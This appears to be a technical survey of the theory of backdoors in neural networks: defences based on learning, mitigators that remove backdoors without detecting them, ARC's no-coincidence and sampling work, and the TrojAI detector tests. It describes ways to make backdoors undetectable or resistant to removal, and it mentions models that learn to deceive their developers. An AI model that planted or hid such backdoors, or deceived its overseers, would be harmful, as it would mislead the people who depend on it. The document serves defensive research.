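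This is surprising because a natural property gives only a yes-or-no answer, whereas a learner has to produce a working circuit. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) describes several results in which a procedure that separates structured objects from random ones is enough to build a learner.

Carmosino and colleagues use a generator that Noam Nisan and Avi Wigderson designed to turn a hard function into pseudorandom bits. Let f be the function to learn. The generator takes a random string z of about n² bits and a list of L sets, each containing n positions in the string. Any two sets share at most log L positions. Applying f to the bits of z in each set gives L output bits, which form the truth table of a new function g_z on log L bits.

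If f has a small circuit, so does g_z, since a circuit can select the bits for any set and apply f to them. For a suitable L, the natural property therefore rejects every g_z. But it accepts a noticeable share of random functions, so it can distinguish the generator's output from random bits.

The learner uses a hybrid argument to turn this failure of the generator into predictions about f. If we replace the L output bits with random ones one at a time, the property's acceptance rate must change noticeably at some position i, where the property's output depends slightly on whether bit i is the correct value of f. To predict f(x), the learner puts x into the positions of set i and tries a random bit as the answer. It keeps the bit if the property rejects the result and flips it if the property accepts.

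To do this, the learner must also know the bits before position i, which are values of f on other sets. Each of those sets shares at most log L positions with set i, so changing x can produce at most L different inputs for it. The learner can query f on all of these inputs beforehand and store the answers.

The resulting predictions are only slightly better than guesses. Carmosino and colleagues therefore apply the procedure to an encoded version of f, designed so that even a weak predictor for the encoding yields an accurate circuit for f. They call this a "play-to-lose" argument. They deliberately build an insecure generator and learn f by breaking it, whereas Razborov and Rudich used a natural property to break a generator that people hoped was secure.

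The running time is polynomial in L. A stronger natural property allows a smaller L, because it still rejects g_z when the circuit for g_z is large compared with its number of input bits. For functions with polynomial-size circuits, the times are:

| Circuit size the property is useful against, for n input bits | Time to learn f |
|---|---|
| 2^(cn), for some c > 0 | Polynomial |
| 2^(n^α), for some α between 0 and 1 | Quasi-polynomial, such as n^(log n) |
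| Anything faster-growing than every polynomial | Subexponential, or 2^(n^o(1)) |

The main application is to AC0[p], which is AC0 with added gates that count modulo a prime p. The lower bounds of Razborov and Smolensky give natural properties of the middle kind for this class, and Carmosino and colleagues used these properties to obtain the first learning algorithm for AC0[p]. Their method doesn't work directly for AC0, which is too weak to compute suitable lists of sets. But Nathan Linial, Yishay Mansour and Nisan had already shown how to learn AC0 in quasi-polynomial time using only random examples.

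A defender can run Carmosino and colleagues' learner because they have f′ and can use it to answer the learner's queries. The learner sets some input bits at random and tries every combination of the others, so the expected share of its queries that land on altered inputs is the same as for random inputs. Other ways of choosing queries could land on altered inputs more often. If ε is small enough for the number of queries, the defender will probably learn f even when f′ has a backdoor.

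This gives a quasi-polynomial-time defence for AC0[p] on uniformly random inputs, if ε is below the inverse of some quasi-polynomial. This defence is slightly slower than Christiano and colleagues' definition of an efficient defence allows. A natural property useful against circuits of exponential size would reduce the running time to polynomial.

*Learning algorithms versus automatability of Frege systems* (2021) describes natural proofs and efficient learning algorithms as equivalent for suitable parameters. Razborov and Rudich's barrier implies that a class with a natural property against it is too weak to contain secure pseudorandom functions. Because of the link to learning, the same property also helps to defend the class against backdoors if the class is at least as powerful as AC0[p].

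The restriction to uniform inputs and membership queries is important. Karchmer (2023), in *Distributional PAC-Learning from Nisan's Natural Proofs*, considers depth-two circuits in which threshold gates feed a single majority gate, much like a network with one hidden layer. Nisan gave a natural proof that some functions need such circuits of exponential size. But Adam Klivans and Alexander Sherstov showed that if certain lattice problems are hard, no efficient algorithm can PAC learn polynomial-size circuits of this kind. Under that assumption, a natural property can't always provide an efficient learner that works from random examples under every distribution.

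Karchmer used Nisan's proof to obtain a weaker form of learning that succeeds for most functions drawn from a known distribution but may fail for the rest. This isn't enough for the backdoor game, because the attacker chooses f and can pick a function on which the learner fails. However, the fact that these circuits are hard to learn doesn't show that they are indefensible, since a class can be defendable without being learnable.

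### The gap at logarithmic depth

There is a large gap between the classes with known defences and the class of all polynomial-size circuits. Christiano and colleagues ask whether one class in this gap, polynomial-size circuits whose depth grows no faster than a constant times log n, is efficiently defendable under reasonable assumptions about which problems are hard. These circuits compute exactly the functions that have polynomial-size Boolean formulas.

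Learning will not provide the defence if standard cryptographic assumptions hold. Kearns and Valiant showed that these circuits are not efficiently PAC learnable if it is hard to find cube roots modulo the product of two large primes. The class also contains TC0, and with it Naor and Reingold's pseudorandom function, so natural properties probably will not provide a defence either.

The attack behind Theorem 5.5 doesn't settle the question either. It would require both the original and the backdoored function to be circuits of logarithmic depth after obfuscation, but an efficient obfuscator is only guaranteed, by definition, to produce circuits of polynomial size. An obfuscator whose output also had logarithmic depth would allow the attack.

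That leaves mechanistic defences, but Read's backdoor is a problem for the simplest of these because his formula has polynomial size. Christiano and colleagues still list the question as open in the 2025 version of their paper, and nobody seems to have answered it since. They also say they have no example of a natural class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently PAC learnable. A defence for circuits of logarithmic depth would provide one, if the assumption about cube roots is correct.

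## Can a backdoor be removed without being detected?

An undetectability theorem shows that a defender can't tell backdoored models from clean ones. But the defender doesn't need to tell them apart if applying the same treatment to every model makes the backdoored ones safe and keeps the clean ones useful.

A little more training on trusted data, the obvious way to remove a backdoor without detecting it, can fail completely. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that an attacker can rebuild any network, with one extra layer and at most a constant factor more weights, so that it computes the same function but gradient descent never changes it. The rebuilt network has enough redundancy that a small change to any single weight doesn't affect the output. Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to the effect of such a change, so it changes none of them. The backdoor would remain even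 if a defender found this suspicious.

Another common treatment, fine-pruning, deletes some of the network's neurons and then trains it a little more. According to *TARE* (2026), whether a given method removes a backdoor also depends on the setting, including how intensely the model was trained on the poisoned data. *TARE* also measures how much a treatment reduces the performance of an unpoisoned model. In one comparison the reduction was 2.34 points, and removing the backdoor did not increase it.

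### What counts as removal?

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) looked for treatments that provably work, which they call mitigators. A mitigator can query the suspect model f′ and draw labelled examples of the real task, but it never reads the model's weights. A global mitigator outputs a new model. A local mitigator takes one input x and outputs only a label for x, so a bank would run it again for each loan application.

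Their definition of security starts with a "canonical" distribution over clean models, which depends on the task but not on f′. A global mitigator is secure if, for every f′ with an error rate of at most ε0, its output has an error rate of at most ε1 and almost the same distribution as a model drawn from the canonical one. In the strongest version, the total variation distance between the two distributions is negligible. The attacker's choice of f′ then has practically no influence on the model the bank ends up using, including which applicants it can still misjudge.

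The guarantee covers every sufficiently accurate f′, so it holds even if the weights contain no evidence of a backdoor. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, the weights contain almost no such evidence.

The bank could meet this definition by throwing f′ away and training its own model, so a mitigator is useful only if it uses fewer resources than training a new model. The bank can check the accuracy of f′ on labelled examples, but it usually has to assume that the task has a particular mathematical structure. The attacker chooses f′ and the input to attack but not the task, whereas in Christiano and colleagues' game the attacker chose the task but not the trigger.

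### Two random queries instead of one

The mitigators are based on random self-reducibility. A function has this property if we can calculate its value at any input x from its values at other inputs, each uniformly random on its own. *Learning Randomized Reductions* (Erata, Paradise and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to work by Goldwasser and Silvio Micali on encryption in the 1980s. Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld later used it to correct programs that give wrong answers on some inputs.

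Parities are the simplest example. Let f be the parity of a secret subset of the input bits, and let + mean exclusive-or, applied bit by bit. For every r,

f(x) = f(x + r) + f(r).

To label x, the defender picks a random r, queries the model at r and at x + r, and combines the two answers.

Suppose f′ is wrong on 1% of inputs. Since r is uniformly random, f′(r) is wrong with probability 1%. For any x, x + r is also uniformly random, so f′(x + r) is wrong with probability 1% too. The combined answer can be wrong only if at least one of these two values is wrong, which happens with probability at most 2%. This holds even if x is a trigger and the attacker chose which inputs f′ gets wrong, because the defender draws r afterwards.

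Repetition lowers the error further. If the defender takes a majority vote over 11 independent choices of r, the result is wrong only if at least six of the estimates are wrong. The probability of this is at most 462 · 0.02^6, or about 3 in 100 million.

For example, let f be the parity of the first and third of three bits, and let the trigger be 101. The correct answer is 0, but f′ returns 1. If r is 110, the defender queries 110 and 011. Both answers are 1, so their exclusive-or is 0, which is correct. The method fails only if r is 000 or 101, because one of the two queries is then the trigger.

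The same method removes the backdoor g_y, which flips f's output when G(x) = y. If f is a parity, 22 queries almost certainly give the correct label for any input, including the trigger s. Deciding in advance whether the circuit has a trigger would still break the generator G. So here removal is easy although detection is infeasible. (Comparing the corrected label with f′(s) would expose the trigger, but only once somebody had submitted it.)

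Parities also show why a suspect model can be worth keeping. Learning a parity from random examples is believed to be infeasible when some labels are wrong at random, and some cryptography relies on this. But learning the parity becomes easy for somebody who can query a mostly correct model.

### Scores instead of bits

Suppose the bank's model returns a credit score, the correct score is a linear function of n numbers describing the applicant, and applicants are spread uniformly over a convex region, such as a ball. The bank can't rely on querying f′ at a random point r and at x − r and adding the answers. The point x − r isn't uniformly random in the region and may lie outside it, so the model's accuracy on ordinary applicants doesn't guarantee a correct answer there.

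Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues instead query two points on a line through x. A linear score changes at a constant rate along the line, so its values at two points determine its value at x. The first point is uniformly random in the region. The second is on the same side of x, at a random distance chosen so that it is also uniformly random.

In n dimensions, the probability density of the second point's distance r from x should be proportional to r^(n−1), not uniform. If x is the centre of a 100-dimensional ball, a uniform distance would put the second point within half the radius half the time, but that inner ball contains only 2^-100 of the volume.

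This method loses precision because extrapolating back to x multiplies small errors by about n. Almost all the volume of a high-dimensional region is near its edge, so the two points are usually close together and far from x. If f′ is within δ/(20n) of the correct score on 99% of inputs, the mitigator's score is within δ for every x, except with negligible probability. With 100 features, guaranteeing a score within 2 points of the correct one therefore requires a model accurate to within 0.001 points on 99% of applicants.

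The mitigator needs no labelled examples, and the number of queries doesn't depend on n. About 6,400 pairs reduce the probability of failure to less than 1 in 100 million. The number of labelled examples needed to train a new linear model grows roughly in proportion to n. For 100 features, the bank could probably collect a few hundred labelled examples and do without f′. Not needing labelled examples matters more when there are many features, but then f′ has to be more precise.

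The attacker can also still shift the score by any amount up to δ, which could push a borderline applicant over the threshold. The bank can limit this by adding a random offset to the score and rounding down to a multiple of 10δ. The attacker can then change the probability of any outcome by at most 10 percentage points, but the score can be off by as much as 11δ. A more elaborate mitigator uses labelled examples to estimate the attacker's bias and subtract it. Its scores are correct on average for every x, provided the noise in the labels is not malicious.

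For a polynomial of degree d, the defender queries d + 1 points on the line and fits a curve through the answers. Erata and colleagues cite Richard Lipton's result that this works exactly in finite fields, such as arithmetic modulo a large enough prime. But with real numbers, the guarantee requires f′ to be 4(80nd²)^d times more precise than the result of the fit, where n is the number of features. For 100 features and degree 2, f′ must be about 4 billion times more precise.

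Some loss of this kind is unavoidable if the defender wants the true value and can only query f′. For example, the polynomial 1 − |x|², where |x| is the distance from the centre of a 100-dimensional unit ball, is 1 at the centre but less than 0.1 on over 99% of the ball. A model that always returns 0 is therefore close to this polynomial there, and it is exactly right if the true function is 0. The defender cannot tell from any number of queries to this model whether the true value at the centre is 0 or 1.

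### Functions made of a few parities

The global mitigator uses the fact that every Boolean function is a weighted sum of parities. If we write bits as +1 and −1, the parity of a subset is the product of its bits. The majority of three bits is

½ · (x1 + x2 + x3 − x1·x2·x3).

A function is τ-heavy if each of its weights is either 0 or at least τ in size. The majority function is therefore ½-heavy, even if the input contains 997 other bits that don't affect its output.

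An algorithm by Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin queries a function to find all the parities that have large weights in it. The mitigator runs this algorithm on f′ to get a list of parities, then estimates the weight of each one from fresh labelled examples, without using f′.

The attacker can influence the result only by changing the list, and a rare backdoor can't do that. Each weight is an average over all inputs, so changing f′ on a share ε of them moves a weight by at most 2ε. For the majority function, the theorem allows f′ to be wrong on up to one input in 576, so no weight moves by more than 0.004. The algorithm can therefore still tell the weights near ½ from those near 0, and it almost certainly produces the same list wherever the errors are.

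The method also covers functions that depend on only log n of their n input bits. Researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn these functions from random examples, but the mitigator runs in polynomial time. The mitigator requires f′ to have an error rate of at most 1/(36n²), which is one error in 36 million for 1,000 input bits. It also requires uniformly random inputs, and real loan applications are not uniformly distributed.

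### Averaging over nearby inputs

Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) proposed a treatment called evaluation-time immunisation, which requires only smoothness. It applies to a model h with outputs between −1 and 1. The defender makes many noisy copies of an input x and uses the average of the model's outputs on them in place of h(x). The noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ in each coordinate.

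Two nearby inputs have nearly the same average, because the noisy copies of each cover almost the same points. If h̃ is the averaged model,

|h̃(x) − h̃(y)| ≤ (e√2/σ) · ‖x − y‖,

where ‖x − y‖ is the ordinary straight-line distance. This holds for every h, however malicious, so a small enough change to an input can't change the answer much.

To show that h̃ is still accurate, the theorem assumes that inputs are uniform over some region and that the true function changes by at most L per unit of distance. Averaging then adds at most 2Lσ√d to the average error, where d is the number of coordinates. If d = 10,000, L = 0.001, σ = 0.5 and the original average error is 0.05, the new average error is at most 0.15. Moving an input by a distance of 0.03 changes the answer by less than a quarter, but flipping one bit from 0 to 1 moves the input by 1, so the protection is slight. A larger σ protects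 against larger changes but allows more error.

An attacker who knows σ can use triggers that change the input by more than the averaging covers. Goldwasser and colleagues note that error-correcting codes can make their signature backdoor survive noise in this way.

The attacker may not need to alter an input. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* gives the example of a tax authority whose supplier secretly favours certain people. The supplier can make the model wrong on a favoured person's data and on everything near it. In a 100-dimensional ball, a region with half the radius contains only 2^-100 of the inputs, so accuracy tests won't reveal it. Averaging the model's answers on noisy copies of the input fails if the copies stay inside this region, because the attacker controls all of those answers. The method for linear scores avoids this problem because it draws each query from across the whole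 ball.

### What would a language model need?

Some assumption about the task is unavoidable. A 2009 theorem by Vitaly Feldman implies that mitigators that only query f′ can't in general be much more efficient than learning from scratch if inputs may have any distribution. If the true function has no structure, correct answers on other inputs give no information about the answer on x, so queries are no more useful than labelled examples.

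To correct a language model with these methods, a defender would need a way to turn any prompt into several others, each of which looks like a random ordinary prompt, and a formula for combining the answers. For parities, exclusive-or provides both, but there is no known equivalent for summarising a contract or writing a program. These tasks also have many acceptable answers, so even correct answers to related prompts might not combine into anything useful.

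Erata and colleagues automated the search for such formulas. Their system runs a program on related random inputs and looks for equations connecting the outputs. It found formulas for 64 of 80 functions when a language model suggested which inputs to try. A simpler version of the system found the first known formula for the sigmoid, a curve common in neural networks. That formula gives the sigmoid's value at x from its values at r and x + r. But all 80 were known mathematical functions, and nobody can write down the function that a language model is supposed to compute.

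*Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) is more encouraging for local methods. It constructs a task with many valid answers on which, under cryptographic assumptions, a defender who does extra computation after seeing the input can resist attacks that defeat every fixed model with the same training budget. However, the task was designed for the proof, the defender trains the model, and the result concerns adversarial inputs, not planted backdoors.

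Kaneko calls removal without detection the natural response when a defender can't obtain representative triggers. No method with a comparable guarantee seems to exist yet for language models. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues leave open whether common real-world tasks have suitable structure, and whether a mitigator could do better by reading the model's weights.

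## Could an explanation of how a network works make detection feasible?

A defender who knows how a network was built can sometimes find a backdoor that nobody could find from the weights alone. With the seed s, a defender can find the backdoor g_y, and with the key K, the one in Christiano and colleagues' obfuscated circuits. ARC hopes to produce explanations of neural networks that would help in a similar way. An algorithm would use these explanations, so they could be as long as the network and just as hard for people to read.

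Using an explanation of a network to detect backdoors could fail because the network's behavior has no short explanation, or because a short explanation exists but takes too long to find. ARC has a precise conjecture that short explanations exist, and a less formal principle about finding them.

### The no-coincidence conjecture

The conjecture grew out of the mathematician Timothy Gowers's idea that apparently outrageous coincidences in mathematics always have a reason. Mathematicians believe, without proof, that every digit appears equally often in π. If 3 made up 11% of the digits, they would expect to find an explanation.

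The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) turns this idea into a statement about reversible circuits. These have as many outputs as inputs, and every gate can be undone, so different inputs always give different outputs. Let C be a reversible circuit from 3n bits to 3n bits. Call C zero-avoiding if no input that ends in n zeros gives an output that also ends in n zeros. (ARC writes this property as P(C).) The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time verifier V, which receives C and an advice string π, such that:

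- For every zero-avoiding C, some π of length polynomial in the size of C makes V accept.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits C, no such π exists.

The property would be an outrageous coincidence if C shuffled the 3n-bit strings completely at random. For n = 10, about a million of the 30-bit inputs end in ten zeros, and each has a chance of about 1 in 1,024 of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros. The probability that none of them gives such an output is about e^(−1024), or 1 in 10^445. For general n, it is about e^(−2^n).

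Some circuits are nevertheless zero-avoiding. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns n zeros at the end into n ones, and this fact could serve as the advice. ARC's idea is that every zero-avoiding circuit has some structure that explains why it is zero-avoiding, and that most random circuits have no such structure.

ARC first tried a simpler property, that a circuit with n input bits and one output bit always returns 1. This didn't work, partly because some of the most natural ways of drawing random circuits mostly produce constant functions, so a circuit that always returns 1 isn't surprising. The verifier also didn't need advice, because it could run the circuit on a few random inputs and accept if every output was 1.

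ARC then considered circuits from 2n bits to n bits that never return all zeros. Sampling inputs can no longer settle whether a circuit has this property, because an all-zero output may be too rare to find. But random circuits of this kind still don't behave like random functions, whereas random reversible circuits do, as far as anyone knows.

### What the verifier may get wrong

Proving that a circuit is zero-avoiding is harder than proving that it is not, which takes only one input that breaks the rule. Given an ordinary circuit D on n bits, we can build a reversible circuit that reads three n-bit strings x, y and z. It changes nothing if D(x) = 1, and flips every bit of z if D(x) = 0. When z is all zeros, the output ends in n zeros exactly when D(x) = 1. So the reversible circuit is zero-avoiding exactly when D never returns 1.

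This makes the problem as hard as any in coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers are easy to check. If V had to reject every circuit that isn't zero-avoiding, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which ARC and most complexity theorists think is false.

V's task is easier because it may accept some circuits that aren't zero-avoiding. Suppose C leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n with no visible pattern. By the same kind of estimate as before, C has about a 37% chance of being zero-avoiding. V must accept the zero-avoiding circuits of this kind, and since nothing obvious distinguishes them from the others, ARC expects V to accept all circuits of this kind.

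The figure of 99% is somewhat arbitrary, and a commenter on ARC's post showed how to raise it with an extra assumption. To prove that V wrongly accepts a circuit C, it is enough to give advice that makes V accept C and an input on which C breaks the rule. Recognising such circuits is therefore an NP problem, and a standard reduction turns any C into another circuit f(C) that breaks the rule exactly when V wrongly accepts C. If C is zero-avoiding, so is f(C), and V accepts both with the right advice. So a stricter verifier can require advice for both circuits and still accept every zero-avoiding circuit.

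The extra assumption is that V rejects f(C) for at least a fixed share δ of the circuits it wrongly accepts, and that the same holds in later rounds. After m rounds, the error rate falls from 1% to at most 1% · (1 − δ)^m. If δ is 10%, reducing the error rate to 0.1% takes 22 rounds. But if each reduction squares the size of the circuit, the exponent in the bound on the running time grows by a factor of 2^22, or about four million, so the stricter verifier would be efficient only in the theoretical sense.

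### Natural proofs with witnesses

Like a natural property, V is an efficient test that separates special objects from most random ones. But V accepts the special objects, whereas a natural property rejects simple functions and accepts random ones. V also reads a circuit instead of a truth table, and its advice may be very hard to find.

Steven Rudich studied natural properties with a similar kind of help in 1997. Tzameret and Zhang (2023), in *Stretching Demi-Bits and Nondeterministic-Secure Pseudorandomness*, explain that Rudich wanted the barrier to cover proofs that provide only short witnesses of hardness, which are easy to check but perhaps hard to find. A test that uses witnesses is called nondeterministic, and it accepts an object if at least one witness passes the check.

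| | Natural property | Rudich's version | ARC's verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads | A truth table | A truth table | A circuit |
| Help | None | A witness | An advice string |
| Accepts | A noticeable share of all functions | A noticeable share of all functions | Every zero-avoiding circuit |
| Rejects | Every function with small circuits | Every function with small circuits | 99% of random circuits |

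Ordinary pseudorandom generators can't support a barrier against nondeterministic tests, because such a test can take the seed as its witness, run the generator and recognise every output. Rudich therefore counted an attack as successful only if it accepts random strings more often than the generator's outputs. He called the outputs super-bits if no nondeterministic circuit of size below 2^(k^ε) can carry out a successful attack, where k is the seed length and ε is a positive constant. If super-bits exist, no natural property is useful against P/poly, even if its test uses witnesses.

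This assumption is stronger than Razborov and Rudich's and has less evidence behind it. Rudich proposed one candidate, based on the problem of finding numbers in a list that add up to a given total, and Tzameret and Zhang knew of no other.

Demi-bits are a weaker alternative. To break them, an attack must accept a noticeable share of random strings and never accept an output of the generator. *Hardness of Range Avoidance* (2025) calls them arguably the natural counterpart of ordinary generators when the adversary is nondeterministic. Until 2023 nobody knew whether a generator that adds one demi-bit to its seed could be made to add two. Tzameret and Zhang showed that it can be made to add k^c, for any constant c below 1. It was still unknown whether demi-bits are enough for Rudich's barrier.

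### Would a similar assumption refute the conjecture?

The obvious attempt is to use an efficient procedure that would turn random bits into zero-avoiding circuits that look random. This fails because V could take those random bits as its advice, rerun the procedure and accept if it got the same circuit. V is again guessing the seed, which is allowed here because it has to recognise structure, not randomness.

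V can also accept any circuit that a fast program can print, if the program is at least ten bits shorter than the circuit's description. If all descriptions are equally likely, fewer than one random circuit in 500 has such a program. A counterexample to the conjecture would therefore need zero-avoiding circuits that can't be compressed in this way. An efficient generator can't produce them, because its seed is a compressed description of the circuit it outputs.

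Super-bits limit what the conjecture could offer a defender. Let G be a generator of super-bits with a long enough output, and let D be the circuit that returns 1 when G(x) = y. The construction above turns D into a reversible circuit that is zero-avoiding exactly when y is not an output of G. A random y is almost certainly not an output of G, so V must accept the circuit when it gets the right advice. V therefore cannot reject a noticeable share of the circuits with y = G(s), because it would then accept random strings more often than outputs of G, which would break G's super-bits.

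So V has to accept nearly every circuit in which somebody has planted a trigger this way. That doesn't contradict the conjecture, because these circuits look nothing like random reversible ones. But it means that V could be useless for certifying that a network has no backdoor, even if the conjecture is true.

Demi-bits lead to a similar conclusion about every other kind of certificate. If G produces demi-bits, any efficient checker that accepts certificates for a noticeable share of the harmless circuits g_y also accepts one for some backdoored circuit. So although a trigger proves that a circuit is backdoored, there may be no short proof that a circuit is harmless.

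### Doubts about the conjecture

ARC acknowledges that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false. Critics pointed out that some true statements have only astronomically long proofs, and that even simple programs can behave in ways nobody can predict without running the programs. They saw no reason why circuits should be different.

ARC replied that an explanation needn't be a proof. It also distinguished outrageous coincidences from ordinary ones. Ten bits can specify 1,024 cases, so about ten of those cases should show a one-in-a-hundred coincidence by chance. Being zero-avoiding is so improbable that chance shouldn't produce it in any circuit of polynomial size. ARC also looked at small zero-avoiding circuits chosen at random and found that the reason was obvious from the circuit. That is some evidence, but a large circuit has far more places where a reason could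 be hidden.

The conjecture may be very hard to prove or disprove. If NP = coNP, the conjecture is true (as long as fewer than 1% of random circuits are zero-avoiding), so disproving it would also prove that NP ≠ coNP and therefore P ≠ NP. ARC suspects that if the conjecture is true, the standard axioms of mathematics are not enough to prove it.

### From circuits to random neural networks

Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, looked for neural networks that could replace the reversible circuits. They needed random networks whose outputs on different inputs are nearly independent. They found that deep and very wide networks meet this requirement exactly when the activation function, which each neuron applies to its weighted sum, is nonlinear and averages zero over inputs drawn from a standard bell curve. The S-shaped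 function tanh qualifies, and so does ReLU if 1/√(2π), about 0.40, is subtracted from its output, which is otherwise never negative.

The difference comes from how correlations change between layers. In a ReLU network with random weights, if two inputs produce uncorrelated values in one layer, the correlation is about 0.32 in the next layer, then 0.49, then 0.60. Different inputs therefore produce more and more similar values in deeper layers. With the shifted ReLU, a correlation of 0.50 falls to 0.43, then 0.36, and eventually approaches zero.

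The calculation ignores some small effects of finite width. It also shows only that the remaining dependence is polynomially small, whereas for random reversible circuits it is exponentially small.

Dunbar and Aaronson then propose a version of the conjecture for tanh networks with n outputs, in which the rare property is that no input makes all n outputs negative. Their formal statement considers the 2^n inputs with n entries of +1 or −1, which seems to be too few. Each input makes all the outputs negative with probability 2^-n, so a random network has one such input on average. If the outputs were independent, about 37% of random networks would have none, and no verifier could accept all of those while rejecting 99% of random networks. Aaronson has described a version with 2n input bits, which avoids this problem.

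Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether the conjecture is true, though Aaronson is sceptical. He suspects that networks with the property would by default have it for some inscrutable reason. He thinks the weights can certainly hide some facts about a network's behaviour, because cryptography can obfuscate them in the worst case. The conjecture concerns whether this also happens in networks that nobody designed to be obscure.

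### The matching sampling principle

In 2025 ARC turned to the more measurable goal of using a network's structure to estimate how often the network misbehaves. The estimate should be at least as accurate as one from sampling (running the network on random inputs and counting how often it misbehaves) and take no more computation.

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example in which a catastrophe happens only if three conditions all hold. Suppose each holds on one input in a million, and an analysis of the network shows that they are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10^-18. Estimating this directly by sampling would take about 10^18 runs, but about three million are enough to estimate each condition's probability separately.

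ARC's general claim is the matching sampling principle. Let M(c, x) be the output of a network on a context c and a random input x. The principle is that for every network there is an explanation π, at most a constant factor longer than the weights, from which an estimator can calculate the average output over x. For any tolerance ε, the estimator takes about as long as 1/ε² runs of the network, and its error satisfies

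E_c[(estimate − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x(M(c, x))],

where E_c and E_x are averages over c and x, and Var_x is the variance over x. Sampling 1/ε² inputs achieves the same accuracy. The context prevents a form of cheating. Without it, π could just state the average output, but π has no room to list the answer for every context.

The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a term ARC hasn't formally defined. Roughly, it must deduce its answer from the network's structure, without assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose a rough analysis suggests that a network's average output is 0, but the network returns 1 on all of the hundred inputs tried. Sampling gives an estimate of 1, while a mechanistic estimator with no further explanation gives 100/2^n, because it counts 1 for each of the hundred tested inputs and still counts 0 for the rest of the 2^n.

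An explanation is of little use if nobody can find it, so ARC also has a "train and explain" version. A second algorithm has access to the training process, including all its random choices, and builds π in about the time training takes. ARC doesn't require π to be checkable.

Aaronson has suggested a possible obstacle to the related idea that an observer could always compress the training record into a short, equally useful digest. Let the record be a long number x and the "model" be b^x mod N, where N is the product of two secret primes p and q. Somebody with x can also compute c^x mod N for other numbers c. The remainder of x after division by (p − 1)(q − 1) would be a perfect digest. For example, if N = 33, x = 1,234,567 leaves a remainder of 7 after division by 20, so 2^x is 2^7 = 128, or 29 modulo 33. But nobody knows how to compute this digest for large N without factoring N. So even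 someone who observed the whole training process might be unable to write down a short explanation that exists.

### Progress on random networks

By the end of 2025, ARC had methods that matched sampling on several problems with random inputs, such as estimating the chance that a random logical formula is true. It had also made partial progress on networks with two layers of weights in which only the second layer is trained.

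Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) improved on sampling rather than only matching it, in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. An MLP is a plain network in which every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next. Their method starts with the known distribution of the inputs and estimates the means, variances and covariances for each layer from those of the layer before, without running any inputs through the network. More accurate versions also track higher-order cumulants, which measure how far the values depart from a bell curve.

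For random networks of fixed depth and large width n, they proved that the method can be n times faster than sampling at the same accuracy, if the required accuracy is high enough. The proof covers polynomial activation functions. In experiments with ReLU networks of width 256, the method's squared error was around 1,000 times smaller than that of sampling with the same amount of compute when the networks had two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times smaller when they had four. With eight hidden layers, the most elaborate version of the method did worse than sampling.

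Rare events matter more for backdoors. Wu and colleagues estimated how often an output would exceed a high threshold, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples. Their relative error was below 30% for events with a probability of around two in a million. Sampling that many times would almost always miss such events. The method still outperformed the alternatives at probabilities down to about two in a hundred million.

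These networks were untrained, with random weights. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) says ARC can't yet fully explain even the simplest trained networks. He thinks good explanations very likely exist, but sees a less than 50% chance that finding them is about as easy as training. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

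### What would a defender gain?

An estimator that matches the accuracy of sampling would not by itself expose a well-hidden backdoor. A trigger with probability 2^-128 changes the average output by far less than any computationally feasible error tolerance, and putting the trigger in the context doesn't help, because the error is also averaged over contexts. Such a trigger is also about 30 orders of magnitude rarer than the rarest events on which Wu and colleagues' method outperformed sampling. A defender would need an explanation that includes the trigger's mechanism, so that the estimator could calculate the trigger's effect directly.

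With such an explanation, the defender could estimate how likely the network is to misbehave on a particular input. Christiano expects this estimate to rise sharply when a model stops trying to do its task, even though the explanation would not include a description of this in words. ARC also wants to flag inputs on which a network's behaviour looks acceptable for an unusual reason, much as the decision-tree defence flags inputs that reach a deep leaf.

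This approach suits developers who train a model themselves and worry that it has learned to deceive them, because they can run the explaining algorithm alongside the training and nobody is deliberately hiding the training record. It doesn't help a bank that buys a network from a dishonest firm, since the firm can supply an explanation of g_y that describes y as a random string and leaves out s. If G is secure, the bank has no efficient way to tell that this explanation is false.

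Obfuscated networks also have short explanations. The punctured key, the trigger and the obfuscator's random bits are enough to explain Christiano and colleagues' backdoored circuit. But under the assumptions of Theorem 5.5, no efficient algorithm can extract them from the weights. Wu and colleagues similarly expect that explaining networks chosen by an adversary will require access to the process that selected them.

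## What do working detectors show about the barrier?

The detectors that people have tested on real networks look for side effects of how someone installed the backdoor, rather than trying to explain the whole network. On some tests, they have caught nearly every backdoor with no false alarms. Whether this is evidence against a barrier depends on which backdoors the tests included.

### Hidden tests in the TrojAI programme

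The largest tests come from TrojAI. For each round, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its partners prepared new clean and backdoored networks. They installed most of the backdoors by adding triggers to training data. The networks ranged from malware classifiers with a few small layers to language models with up to 9 billion weights. Competing teams received some of the networks, labelled as clean or backdoored. They submitted detectors as finished software, and NIST ran these on networks the teams had never seen.

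Reese and colleagues report most results as an AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a detector gives a random backdoored network a higher score than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. An AUC doesn't specify a detection rate or a false positive rate, because both depend on the score at which the user sets the alarm. If the scores of clean and backdoored networks follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 0.91 catches about a third of backdoored networks when the alarm is set to wrongly flag 1% of clean ones.

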